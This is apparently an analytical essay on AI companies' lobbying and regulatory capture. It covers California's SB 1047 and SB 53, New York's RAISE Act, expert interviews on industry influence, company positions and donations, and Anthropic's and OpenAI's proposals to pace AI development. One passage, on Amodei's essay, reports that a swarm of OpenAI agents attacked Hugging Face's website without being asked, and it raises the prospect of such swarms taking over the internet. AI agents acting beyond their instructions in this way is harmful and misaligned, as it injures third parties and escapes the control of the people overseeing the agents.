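| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | No licence, but a ban on unreasonable risk | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% |
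| SB 53, 2025 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties above $500 million in revenue | None | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, original version | Developers of such models that have spent over $100 million on training computation | No licence, but a ban on unreasonable risk | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE Act, amended version | Same as SB 53 | Compulsory registration | $1 million, then $3 million |

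New York's registration rule comes closest to a licence. Under the amendment introduced in the New York State Senate (2026), a large developer may not develop or operate an advanced model in the state without filing a statement of who owns it and paying a share of the regulator's costs. But the amendment does not let the regulator reject a statement because the model is dangerous. The fine for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a company with $500 million in revenue could easily pay.

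None of the three laws would have much effect on a company that earns $50 million and trains modest models. The thresholds differ most for a start-up with rich investors and no revenue. Suppose such a company has raised $2 billion and spends $300 million training one model above the computing threshold. SB 1047 would have imposed all its duties on this company, but SB 53 imposes only its lighter ones until the company's revenue exceeds $500 million. The change to a revenue test therefore lowered the barrier for the start-ups most likely to challenge OpenAI or Anthropic.

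A newcomer that finds a cheaper way to train can avoid the rules altogether. The Chinese company DeepSeek estimated that the final training run of its V3 model cost under $6 million, far below any of these thresholds. The original RAISE Act covered models trained on a larger model's outputs if the training cost more than $5 million, but only if the company had spent more than $100 million in total on training advanced models.

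### What the rules would do to open-weight models

An exemption for small companies would not necessarily cover the open-weight models they use, since a large company may have published them. Licensing could affect these models most. Nobody can recall a model that others have downloaded, so a cautious agency might refuse to license the publication of any powerful one.

SB 1047 was less severe than some critics feared, because its shutdown requirement covered only the copies of a model that the developer controlled. But developers would have had to take reasonable care that modified versions of their models did not pose an unreasonable risk, and their tests would have had to account for changes other people might make. A company that publishes a model can't stop strangers from removing its safeguards, so it would have faced a legal risk that a closed developer could largely avoid.

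This burden applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Small companies could still have downloaded such a model and adapted it cheaply without taking on the original developer's duties. But they would have suffered indirectly if a company such as Meta had stopped publishing its best models because of the risk.

SB 53 covers open-weight models but doesn't ban publishing them. A large developer must publish its risk assessments and follow its own plan whether or not it releases the model's parameters. The plan must explain how the company protects "unreleased" parameters from theft, so that requirement doesn't prevent publication. The original RAISE Act's ban on unreasonable risk could have discouraged publication, much as SB 1047 might have, but the amendment removed that ban.

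### Andrew Ng's accusation

In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain and invests in AI start-ups, accused companies training large models of pushing governments to "place large regulatory burdens on competitors", including open-weight developers. He also accused a prominent supporter of SB 1047 of a conflict of interest, since a law that imposes compliance burdens creates customers for businesses that help companies comply.

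Ng did not think everyone who exaggerates the danger is lying. He had seen people begin with mild statements, receive attention and praise, and become more alarmist. Later they felt obliged to stay consistent with what they had said. This is close to motivated belief. He also admitted that a particular person's motives are hard to guess, and said he preferred to argue about a policy's effects.

The thresholds in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act are a strong argument against his view on that point, because they put the heaviest burdens on the largest companies, including those he suspects of wanting the rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta also all opposed SB 1047, which would be surprising if they expected to benefit from it.

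Training costs may also make a regulatory barrier unnecessary. An economist told Wei, Ezell and colleagues that the theory "just simply doesn't apply" to "billion-dollar training runs" (*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, 2024). The $30 million in the earlier example would be only 3% of the cost of such a run. A think-tank executive told them that AI companies were not yet trying to build regulatory barriers because they had not yet commercialised their products successfully. That argument was reasonable in early 2024, but it no longer holds now that Anthropic has succeeded commercially.

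Ng's accusation is more plausible for open-weight models, especially under licensing or SB 1047. A company that charges for its model has reason to dislike a rival that gives one away, and the rival earns little from each download to cover the legal risk. However, closed developers would gain from that legal burden even if legislators imposed it purely for safety. Ng also has an interest, since start-ups benefit from free models, although he is open about being "strongly pro open source".

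### Seventeen interviews about influence

Wei and colleagues looked for capture more systematically. They count a policy as capture only if it harms the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers, so a good law that companies lobbied for would not qualify.

The researchers interviewed more than 17 policy experts in January and February 2024, in 17 sessions of 40 to 60 minutes, one of them with a group. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and people from think tanks. Most were from the United States and a few were from Europe. The interviewer asked what the industry wanted, showed them a list of ways companies can influence policy, and asked which mattered most for AI. Two of the researchers then independently sorted the answers into categories.

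| Channel | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbyists hold meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies give researchers money and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold facts or share only helpful ones | 9 |
| Status | Officials defer to famous executives and engineers | 7 |
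| Media capture | Companies sponsor articles and events or befriend journalists | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies give politicians money, speaking invitations and other favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies delay the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Companies send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

The experts also discussed the revolving door, through which people move between jobs in government and the industry. A senior aide to Senator Chuck Schumer joined Microsoft, which was then the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum. In France, the former minister Cédric O co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for an exemption in the European Union's AI Act that would have helped the company.

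Companies often set the agenda with arguments unrelated to extinction. The experts described them telling officials that regulation would mean losing the race with China, or that legislators had to choose between safety and innovation. Developers also announced voluntary safety policies, which could become the starting point for later laws.

Most of the experts did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. The idea of companies using regulation to weaken competitors came up in only three interviews, and two of those experts doubted it. The majority worried more that the industry would get weak rules or none at all.

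These counts measure how many interviews identified a channel as important. They don't measure how often companies used it or whether it changed a law. The researchers did not choose their experts at random, and they contacted nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They also set out to find harmful influence, so the list they showed people may have prompted some answers. The experts disagreed about what regulation should achieve, naming 14 goals, which makes it hard to agree on when a policy harms the public. The interviews took place before California or New York had passed any of these laws.

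Interviews can reveal things that public records do not, such as who attends a private dinner. Wei and colleagues supplemented their interviews with documents and news reports. They cite a finding that industry had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023, which fits the experts' emphasis on advocacy.

### When the regulator depends on the developer

An official can end up with an industry's view without taking a job or a gift. If only the developer has tested an unreleased model, the official may have to rely on the developer's account of what the model can do. Wei and colleagues call the broader process information capture.

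Developers can exploit this position by withholding facts. One example the experts gave was that OpenAI published fewer details about GPT-4 than about its earlier models. A company can also publish only its best safety work, or choose the measure by which officials judge it. A former congressional staffer said companies like to argue over technical details because they know those details better. The staffer compared arguing with them to debating the armed forces using statistics that only the armed forces can produce.

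California's SB 53 leaves much of this advantage in place. Large developers decide which capabilities count as dangerous, assess their own models and send the state summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use. They can also propose the schedule for these summaries, whereas in New York the regulator must agree to it. The California law also gives developers a reason to promise little. A company that promises outside testing before every release could be fined up to $1 million for skipping it once, while a company that promises only to consider outside testing could skip it without breaking its promise.

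The law does include some protection. Developers must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and they must report critical incidents within 15 days. They may not punish employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger to the authorities. SB 1047 would have gone further by giving an auditor access to unredacted documents, although the developer would have hired the auditor. Better information would not necessarily lead regulators to make a rule stricter, since they might also learn that a requirement was pointless.

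### Weak rules can be captured rules

The airlines in Stigler's example profited from a regulator that was too strict with newcomers. An industry can also capture its regulation by keeping it weak. The experts in Wei and colleagues' study gave examples such as exemptions for particular companies and rules that move responsibility from the developer of a model to the businesses that use it. Some companies may support a law in public and try to soften it in private.

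A company can benefit more from a weak law than from no law. A former congressional staffer suggested that large companies may want their existing practices made into legal requirements, because they would pay little more while their competitors had to catch up. California's SB 53 partly fits this description. Legislators wrote in the law that the major developers had already adopted safety plans voluntarily, but its $500 million threshold spares the small competitors that would have had the most catching up to do.

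A weak law can also block stronger ones. SB 53 overrides any rule on developers' management of catastrophic risk that a California city or county has adopted since the start of 2025. This may be sensible, because it saves companies from following dozens of different local rules, but it also prevents cities and counties from setting stricter ones.

The weakening of New York's law could be an example of capture. Companies may have obtained the lower fines and the removal of the ban on unreasonable risk by lobbying, or the governor may have wanted the two states' rules to match. The legal texts don't show why the law was changed. Showing capture would require evidence that companies influenced the changes and that the changes left the public worse off.

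People who accuse others of regulatory capture can benefit from the accusation too. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some companies and investors who make this accusation while seeking less regulation for themselves. They also cite research on Boston, where claims that the taxi industry had captured its regulators helped justify deregulating it. An AI company that wanted no rules could similarly describe every proposed rule as an attempt at capture by its competitors.

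## What have AI companies asked governments for?

AI companies have used letters, formal submissions and draft laws to tell governments what they want, and some have spent heavily on elections. The table compares five developers with Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, xAI and many smaller AI companies. Federal preemption means that a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. A dash means the company took no prominent public position.

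| Company | EU AI Act (code of practice, 2025) | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Opposed | Asked for changes | Welcomed the signed law | Asked for it in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Signed | Cautiously favourable after amendments | Endorsed | Had doubts, then welcomed the signed law | Opposed a ten-year ban on state laws in 2025, drafted a narrower override in 2026 |
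| Google | Signed with reservations | Opposed | – | – | Asked for it in 2025 |
| Meta | Refused to sign | Opposed | Called the signed law "a positive step" | – | Lobbied for it in 2025 |
| xAI | Signed only the safety chapter | Musk supported it | – | – | – |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Does not apply to investors | Opposed | Criticised | Opposed | Campaigned for it |

These companies gave the least support to SB 1047, the strictest of the three state bills. They were more supportive of SB 53 and the RAISE Act, especially after governors had signed them and it was too late to block their passage.

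### Laws in Europe and the states

The European Union's AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign its code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the rules for general-purpose models. Meta said the code went further than the Act, and xAI objected to the code's chapters on copyright and transparency.

OpenAI had tried to soften the EU's AI Act before it became law. In June 2023, a month after Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency, Time magazine published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials the previous September. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. The final Act put general-purpose models under separate and mostly lighter duties, but OpenAI's lobbying may not have been the reason, since Google and Microsoft had lobbied for much the same thing. The paper did not flatly contradict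 Altman's testimony, because GPT-3 could have fallen below his threshold for licences.

In August 2024 OpenAI told California that the federal government should regulate the most advanced models, instead of the state doing so through SB 1047. Anthropic had sought changes to the bill in July, objecting to a proposed new state agency and to letting the state punish a developer before any harm had happened. Legislators made many of the changes it wanted, and Dario Amodei then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". That was more support than OpenAI, Google or Meta gave. Anthropic would have had little reason to weaken the bill if it mainly wanted the law to hurt competitors.

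Anthropic endorsed SB 53, California's AI safety bill, in September 2025. The bill mostly required large developers to do things that Anthropic already did, so Anthropic gave up little by endorsing it. The month before, OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to let companies comply with the state's rules by following federal or European ones. OpenAI's lawyers also subpoenaed Encode, a small advocacy group that supported SB 53, for its communications about the bill. OpenAI was then fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk and said it wanted to know whether he was funding its critics, though it is not obvious why that would require Encode's communications about SB 53.

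Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark complained in June 2025 that New York's RAISE Act might be too hard on smaller companies. A company that hoped to use compliance requirements to drive out small competitors would not have raised this concern.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, and lobbyists for Google and Meta pressed the Senate to keep it. Amodei opposed the ban in The New York Times, arguing that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". His forecast of transformative AI supported an argument against what most of the industry wanted, because a ten-year ban looks far more reckless to someone who expects upheaval within two years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

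President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress, through an executive order in December 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the order as protection from "an inconsistent and costly compliance regime". An executive order cannot by itself cancel state laws, so companies still wanted a federal statute. By June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had drafted one that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

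### The submissions of March 2025

Early in 2025 the White House invited suggestions for its AI action plan. In their March replies, OpenAI and Anthropic both told the government to expect extraordinary AI soon. OpenAI wrote that the American industry was approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake it by 2030. Anthropic expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, by which it meant systems that could match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work by themselves for days or weeks.

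| Subject | OpenAI's request | Anthropic's request |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | Relief for developers that cooperate voluntarily with the federal government | None |
| Testing | A voluntary partnership with government | More government capacity to test models for threats to national security |
| Chip exports | Controls, combined with promotion of American AI abroad | Tighter controls and fewer loopholes |
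| Copyright | Freedom to train on copyrighted works | None |
| Power and buildings | Special economic zones and faster permits | 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027 |
| Government use | Faster adoption | Faster adoption |

Some of these requests depend more than others on the forecast of transformative AI. Fifty gigawatts is roughly the output of fifty large nuclear reactors, and governments would not hurry to build that much for ordinary office software. Testing models for threats to national security also makes sense mainly if they may become dangerous.

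OpenAI's request on copyright depends much less on the forecast. Any company that trains on other people's books would prefer not to pay for them, even if its product will never be more than moderately useful. OpenAI used the forecast to make refusal look damaging. It argued that if Chinese developers could use data that American ones could not, "the race for AI is effectively over".

Like OpenAI, Google asked for preemption and copyright exceptions in its submission, but it relied much less on AGI and complained that policymakers had paid "disproportionate attention to the risks". Since Google wanted the same favours anyway, OpenAI probably used its AGI forecast to argue for them, rather than wanting them because it expected AGI.

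Anthropic's requests were also partly self-interested. Tighter chip controls would hold back its Chinese competitors and cost Anthropic almost nothing, since it buys chips rather than sells them. This resembles raising rivals' costs, except that the rivals are abroad. Anthropic also wanted electricity and the government as a customer. But the expanded testing it requested would have applied to its own models, and it made that request to an administration that had just revoked its predecessor's AI policy.

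### Money in the midterm elections

People in the AI industry funded both sides of the debate over regulation in the 2026 midterm elections, though not equally. Much of the money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

| Recipient | Donors | Sum | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Mainly Andreessen Horowitz, and Greg and Anna Brockman | $125 million raised in 2025, by its own count | A light national framework in place of state laws |
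| Meta's own committees | Meta | $65 million planned | State candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Public First Action | Anthropic, among others | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 | Candidates who favour AI safety rules |
| MAGA Inc. | Greg and Anna Brockman, among others | $25 million from the Brockmans in 2025 | Support for President Trump |

The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that election records put OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife among the largest individual donors to MAGA Inc. The $25 million came from the couple personally, not from OpenAI, but officials are likely to remember that Brockman works there.

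The figures for Leading the Future and Meta add up to $190 million, more than nine times Anthropic's donation. The comparison is rough because some of the money was only planned and Public First Action had other donors. Even so, the gap is evidence against the idea that the industry as a whole was paying for strict rules.

Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Such a campaign can discourage other legislators from sponsoring similar bills even if its target wins. In North Carolina, a group linked to Public First Action spent about $1.6 million to support Representative Valerie Foushee, who narrowly won her Democratic primary in March 2026. Nobody can tell from one close race whether the money decided it, or whether voters were thinking about AI at all. In November, voters elected legislators who oppose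 data centres, a result that no donor in the table can have wanted.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

Before Amodei asked for a slowdown, critics were already accusing Anthropic of using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily follow. David Sacks, who had been Trump's chief AI adviser, repeated his version of this charge in August 2026. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei defends his approach to regulation* (2026), a newsletter column, summarises Amodei's reply that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that would slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. Amodei pointed to exemptions based on revenue and training costs, and the thresholds in SB 53 support him. Sacks answered that any regulator would become "a DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that license drivers and are notorious for their queues.

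In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors (recursive self-improvement). He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents, without being asked to, attacked the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

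His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic would start immediately, and governments should require the others to follow.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The second step needs the government's help because competition law may forbid it. Suppose two companies split a market equally and each spends $40 billion a year on better models. If both cut their spending to $20 billion, neither falls behind and each saves $20 billion. If only one cuts, it loses customers. The companies would like such an agreement even if AI were safe, and customers would get worse models. A real danger could justify the agreement, but officials would have to judge that danger largely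 on evidence from the companies that would save the money. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) reported that nobody knew whether competition authorities would allow such an agreement.

Altman replied on X the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call*). He also promised to let evaluators in. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis thought the direction was correct but the details were unfinished. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

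In March 2025, OpenAI asked for a voluntary partnership in a submission under the name of its policy chief, Chris Lehane. Huamani reports that a few days before the essay, Lehane wrote that the company wanted mandatory national safety requirements and would support international rules on when AI development should slow or stop. The Hugging Face attack could explain the change, either because it frightened OpenAI's leaders or because it made some regulation unavoidable and they wanted to help write it.

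Some critics saw the plan as a bid for advantage. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that the word "frontier" in Amodei's essay "sounds like statesmanship and functions like a moat". Karpf thought Amodei was sincere but argued that every part of the plan would benefit Anthropic. In his view, Anthropic was winning the race and wanted the government to impose on everyone the tests it already ran. He predicted that Anthropic would revise the proposals whenever they got in its way.

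Karpf's most specific objection is that the evaluators would lack the legal power of bank supervisors. The law places supervisors inside banks and backs them with the threat of heavy fines. Without that, he expects evaluators to behave more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He also expects evaluators who earn much less than the engineers beside them to end up applying for engineering jobs at the companies they evaluate.

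An assessment by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives an early idea of how such access works. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research inside the company. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been removed. This disclosure is better than concealment, but outsiders cannot check the conclusions against the missing evidence. Anthropic's reason may be good, but they cannot tell, because a company with something to hide would give the same one.

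### The White House accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*."

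Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks treated it as settling the matter, writing that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely, so both men could claim to have read it correctly.

Zuckerberg, who had opposed a coordinated slowdown, announced at the White House that the companies would develop "robust internal controls". The result was much closer to his position than to Amodei's, although it included the outside evaluators Amodei wanted.

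The public seems to have wanted more than a voluntary accord. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from 17 to 20 September, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing AI development would be good, The Straits Times reported. A voluntary accord lets a government show these voters, five weeks before an election, that it has acted, while requiring little of the companies. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but named no members.

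### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft of a federal law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It would override some state AI laws. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the main terms:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.
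- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.
- Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine the companies and their models.
- The companies could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results.
- Evaluators who found such an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours.

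Anthropic's draft uses casualty and damage figures to limit when the government may act. The figures resemble those in California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that developers must plan for. On this description, officials could not use the power against a model that was likely to help someone make a chemical weapon, or one that would become dangerous only after a year of further work by its users.

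Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. He considered the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Obernolte and Trahan, and feared that passing the draft would prevent stronger rules later. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry". Gold (2026) described the company as on the defensive in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*. Within four days of the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

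The company's explanations do not fit together very well. In October a spokesperson defended the draft and said it represented proposals Anthropic had promoted openly since June, "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". On 7 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the company's framework in legal language and that his team had gone further than it was supposed to. He called the document something less than a formal bill, admitted mistakes and said he had not read it.

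Both accounts could be partly true. A published framework can say that the government should be able to stop dangerous models, but the lawyer who turns that into a statute has to decide how dangerous a model must be and who must prove it, and those decisions determine how strong the law is. Still, a spokesperson who thought the team had exceeded its instructions probably wouldn't have recommended the result to Congress.

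If Amodei did not read the draft, its weakness tells us little about whether he believes his own warnings and more about Anthropic. A company's lobbyists can pursue its commercial interests while its chief executive writes sincere essays about danger, without anyone lying. Karpf's prediction also looks more accurate after the leak, since Anthropic asked for less in private than its public statements suggested. Amodei had opposed a ten-year ban on state laws with no federal standard to replace them, and this draft included a federal standard, so its override of state laws was not a complete reversal.

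### Limits on capability

In late November the companies began proposing limits on AI itself. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki wanted to base these limits on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity is *e* to the power *L*, where *L* is the model's average loss per piece of text, measured in natural logarithms. A model with a perplexity of 8 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely continuations. Companies might agree, for example, not to go below 7 until they could show that they understood and could monitor their models well enough. They would all have to use the same test text, since some kinds of text are much easier to predict than others.

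Altman and Brockman adopted the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They gave human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how much more capable than people superintelligence becomes. Faisal (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as safety methods and people's own abilities improved. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that each step up would require safeguards first. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

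An investor could still read the statement as advertising OpenAI's power. But a ceiling also limits how much OpenAI can gain, and OpenAI did not need to mention that limit to advertise its power.

Anthropic's chief scientist replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw three problems with using loss as a limit. First, loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Second, companies could game the limit. Third, it would encourage them to move more of their effort into reinforcement learning. A developer could stop the first stage of training just above the agreed perplexity, spend the rest of its computing power on the later stage and still produce a much more capable model.

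Unlike a compliance cost, a limit of this kind would stop the leader first and let everyone else catch up, so a company that wanted to protect its lead should dislike it, unless it expected to lose that lead soon. Neither company had committed to a particular number, so neither had yet lost anything by making its proposal.

Amodei made a more definite offer, also on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He asked for a federal law requiring risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI's role in improving AI, and a slower pace overall. In the meantime, Anthropic would not use a new leading model for research on improving AI during the first 14 days after training it. The company might lengthen the wait later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic had also postponed the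 first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks.

Parekh (2026) noted in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei wanted the law to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for research. If a company finishes a new leading model every 90 days, a 14-day wait lets it use its newest model for research about 84% of the time. With a 60-day wait this falls to 33%, and with a 90-day wait its researchers are always one model behind. Anthropic was willing to wait roughly 14 days on its own, and would accept roughly 90 if its competitors had to do the same.

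Critics who fear catastrophe accuse Anthropic of asking for too little, given what it says it believes, rather than of exaggerating the danger. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the proposal to slowing a car from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He assumed that six generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous capabilities, so six waits of 14 days would add up to only 12 weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called the essay a step in the right direction but wanted an early pause on AI research and then an international agreement, because he thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years.

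Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, to $98.85, Parekh reports. Investors evidently did not think the delay would do the company much harm. They may even have expected weaker competition if all developers had to slow down, but the shares had moved by similar amounts on other days without such news.

### Strict rules, weak rules and sincere concern

Regulatory capture through strict rules explains only part of this record. It could explain why Anthropic supported tighter chip controls and asked governments to require other companies to admit evaluators, as Anthropic had already agreed to do. It could also explain agreements to slow down, if they saved the leading companies money and froze their market shares. It does not explain why OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, or why Anthropic supported exemptions for small companies.

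Capture through weak rules explains far more of what AI companies have asked for. Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz wanted to override state laws when there was hardly any federal law to replace them. OpenAI asked for the same in 2025, after lobbying for lighter treatment in Europe. The largest political donations went to groups that opposed state regulation. The accord relied on companies to police themselves, and Anthropic's draft would have restricted the government's power to block models. Most of Wei and colleagues' experts feared in early 2024 that the industry would get weak rules or none, and they appear to have been right.

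A company can ask for weak rules without capturing its regulators. In most of these cases, there is no proof that the company's influence changed the policy or left the public worse off. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, has argued since 2023 that AI will save the world and that strict rules would let large companies form a cartel. He may well believe this, although he also profits if people agree with him.

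The best evidence of sincere concern is when a company acts against its own financial interests. Musk supported SB 1047 although it would have covered xAI. Anthropic's $20 million donation was about 0.4% of its 2025 revenue, so it is weak evidence. The six-week delay could cost more. In August Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. If its next model would add 10% to that, starting six weeks late would cost about $750 million. This assumes that Anthropic would otherwise have been ready to start in November, which outsiders cannot verify.

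OpenAI's behaviour is harder to interpret. Altman said in September that it would not go public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Waiting was less costly than it sounds, because OpenAI could still seek private money. It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

A company's public support for regulation is therefore weak evidence of what its lobbyists ask for. In American lobbying reports, companies must disclose how much they spend and which bills they discuss, but not which side they take or what wording they suggest. The public learned about Anthropic's draft only because somebody gave it to Politico.

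## Do developers believe their own claims, and have they been right?

Developers' old statements, private papers and personal sacrifices can help distinguish between lying, selection and motivated belief. This evidence cannot show whether their claims are true, so their past forecasts need a separate test.

### Before there was money in it

On 27 October 2013, Dario Amodei joined a long discussion about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked. MIRI (2014) listed Amodei as a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. OpenAI did not yet exist, and Amodei had no AI product to sell.

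In the transcript of Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Amodei talked about "potentially world-ending AIs", but mostly to argue that Yudkowsky exaggerated the danger. He suggested that many such systems would fail first because they misunderstood the world. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that learns to make people smile and ends up covering the universe with smiley faces, and Amodei replied that only a very strangely written AI would do that. He also thought it should not be too hard to examine the inner workings of an AI that only answers questions.

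By July 2017 Amodei was working on safety at OpenAI, then a nonprofit with about 55 staff. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world* (Wiblin 2017), he said he saw no reason in principle why AGI could not destroy humanity. But he called this a "tail risk" and disagreed with people at MIRI who thought it was the default outcome. He thought there was perhaps a more than 50% chance that researchers would see how to make AI safe as AGI approached. When Wiblin asked who would get the money if OpenAI built something very profitable, Amodei said he had "no interest in getting rich from AGI" and expected AGI to change the meaning of money.

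Amodei became much more alarmed about AI after he had a company, although by 2026 he had been concerned for at least 13 years. In 2017 he said that he was not trying to slow AI down. By 2026 he was asking governments to help him slow it down and putting the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Alexander's claim that the leaders of AI companies gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies is therefore too strong in Amodei's case.

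Progress in AI seems a more likely cause of the change than his growing stake in Anthropic. The technology improved enormously over the same years, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who ran no AI company, became alarmed too.

Amodei's plan for companies to slow down together also has an early version. In 2017 he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. According to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Hedley proposed a coalition of AI labs that would eventually coordinate with an international body to avert an arms race. The proposal cannot have been meant to protect Anthropic's lead, because Anthropic did not exist yet, but it could have helped OpenAI, which was then smaller than DeepMind.

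These records are good evidence that money did not create Amodei's concern, but they do not show whether money affects how often he voices it. Such records would also be expected if people who already had these concerns were more likely to start or join AI companies. Sam Altman's early warning is weaker evidence than Amodei's, because he published it in February 2015 and was discussing an AI lab with Elon Musk by that summer.

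### The papers from Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman in 2024, accusing them of turning a charity he had helped fund into a business. In May 2026 a jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The court did not decide whether the accusation was true, and Musk's lawyers said they would appeal.

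The trial made public many of the founders' emails and private notes. The judge did not want a debate about the dangers of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The lawyers therefore chose documents for what they revealed about the nonprofit and who would control it, so they are an incomplete record of what the founders feared.

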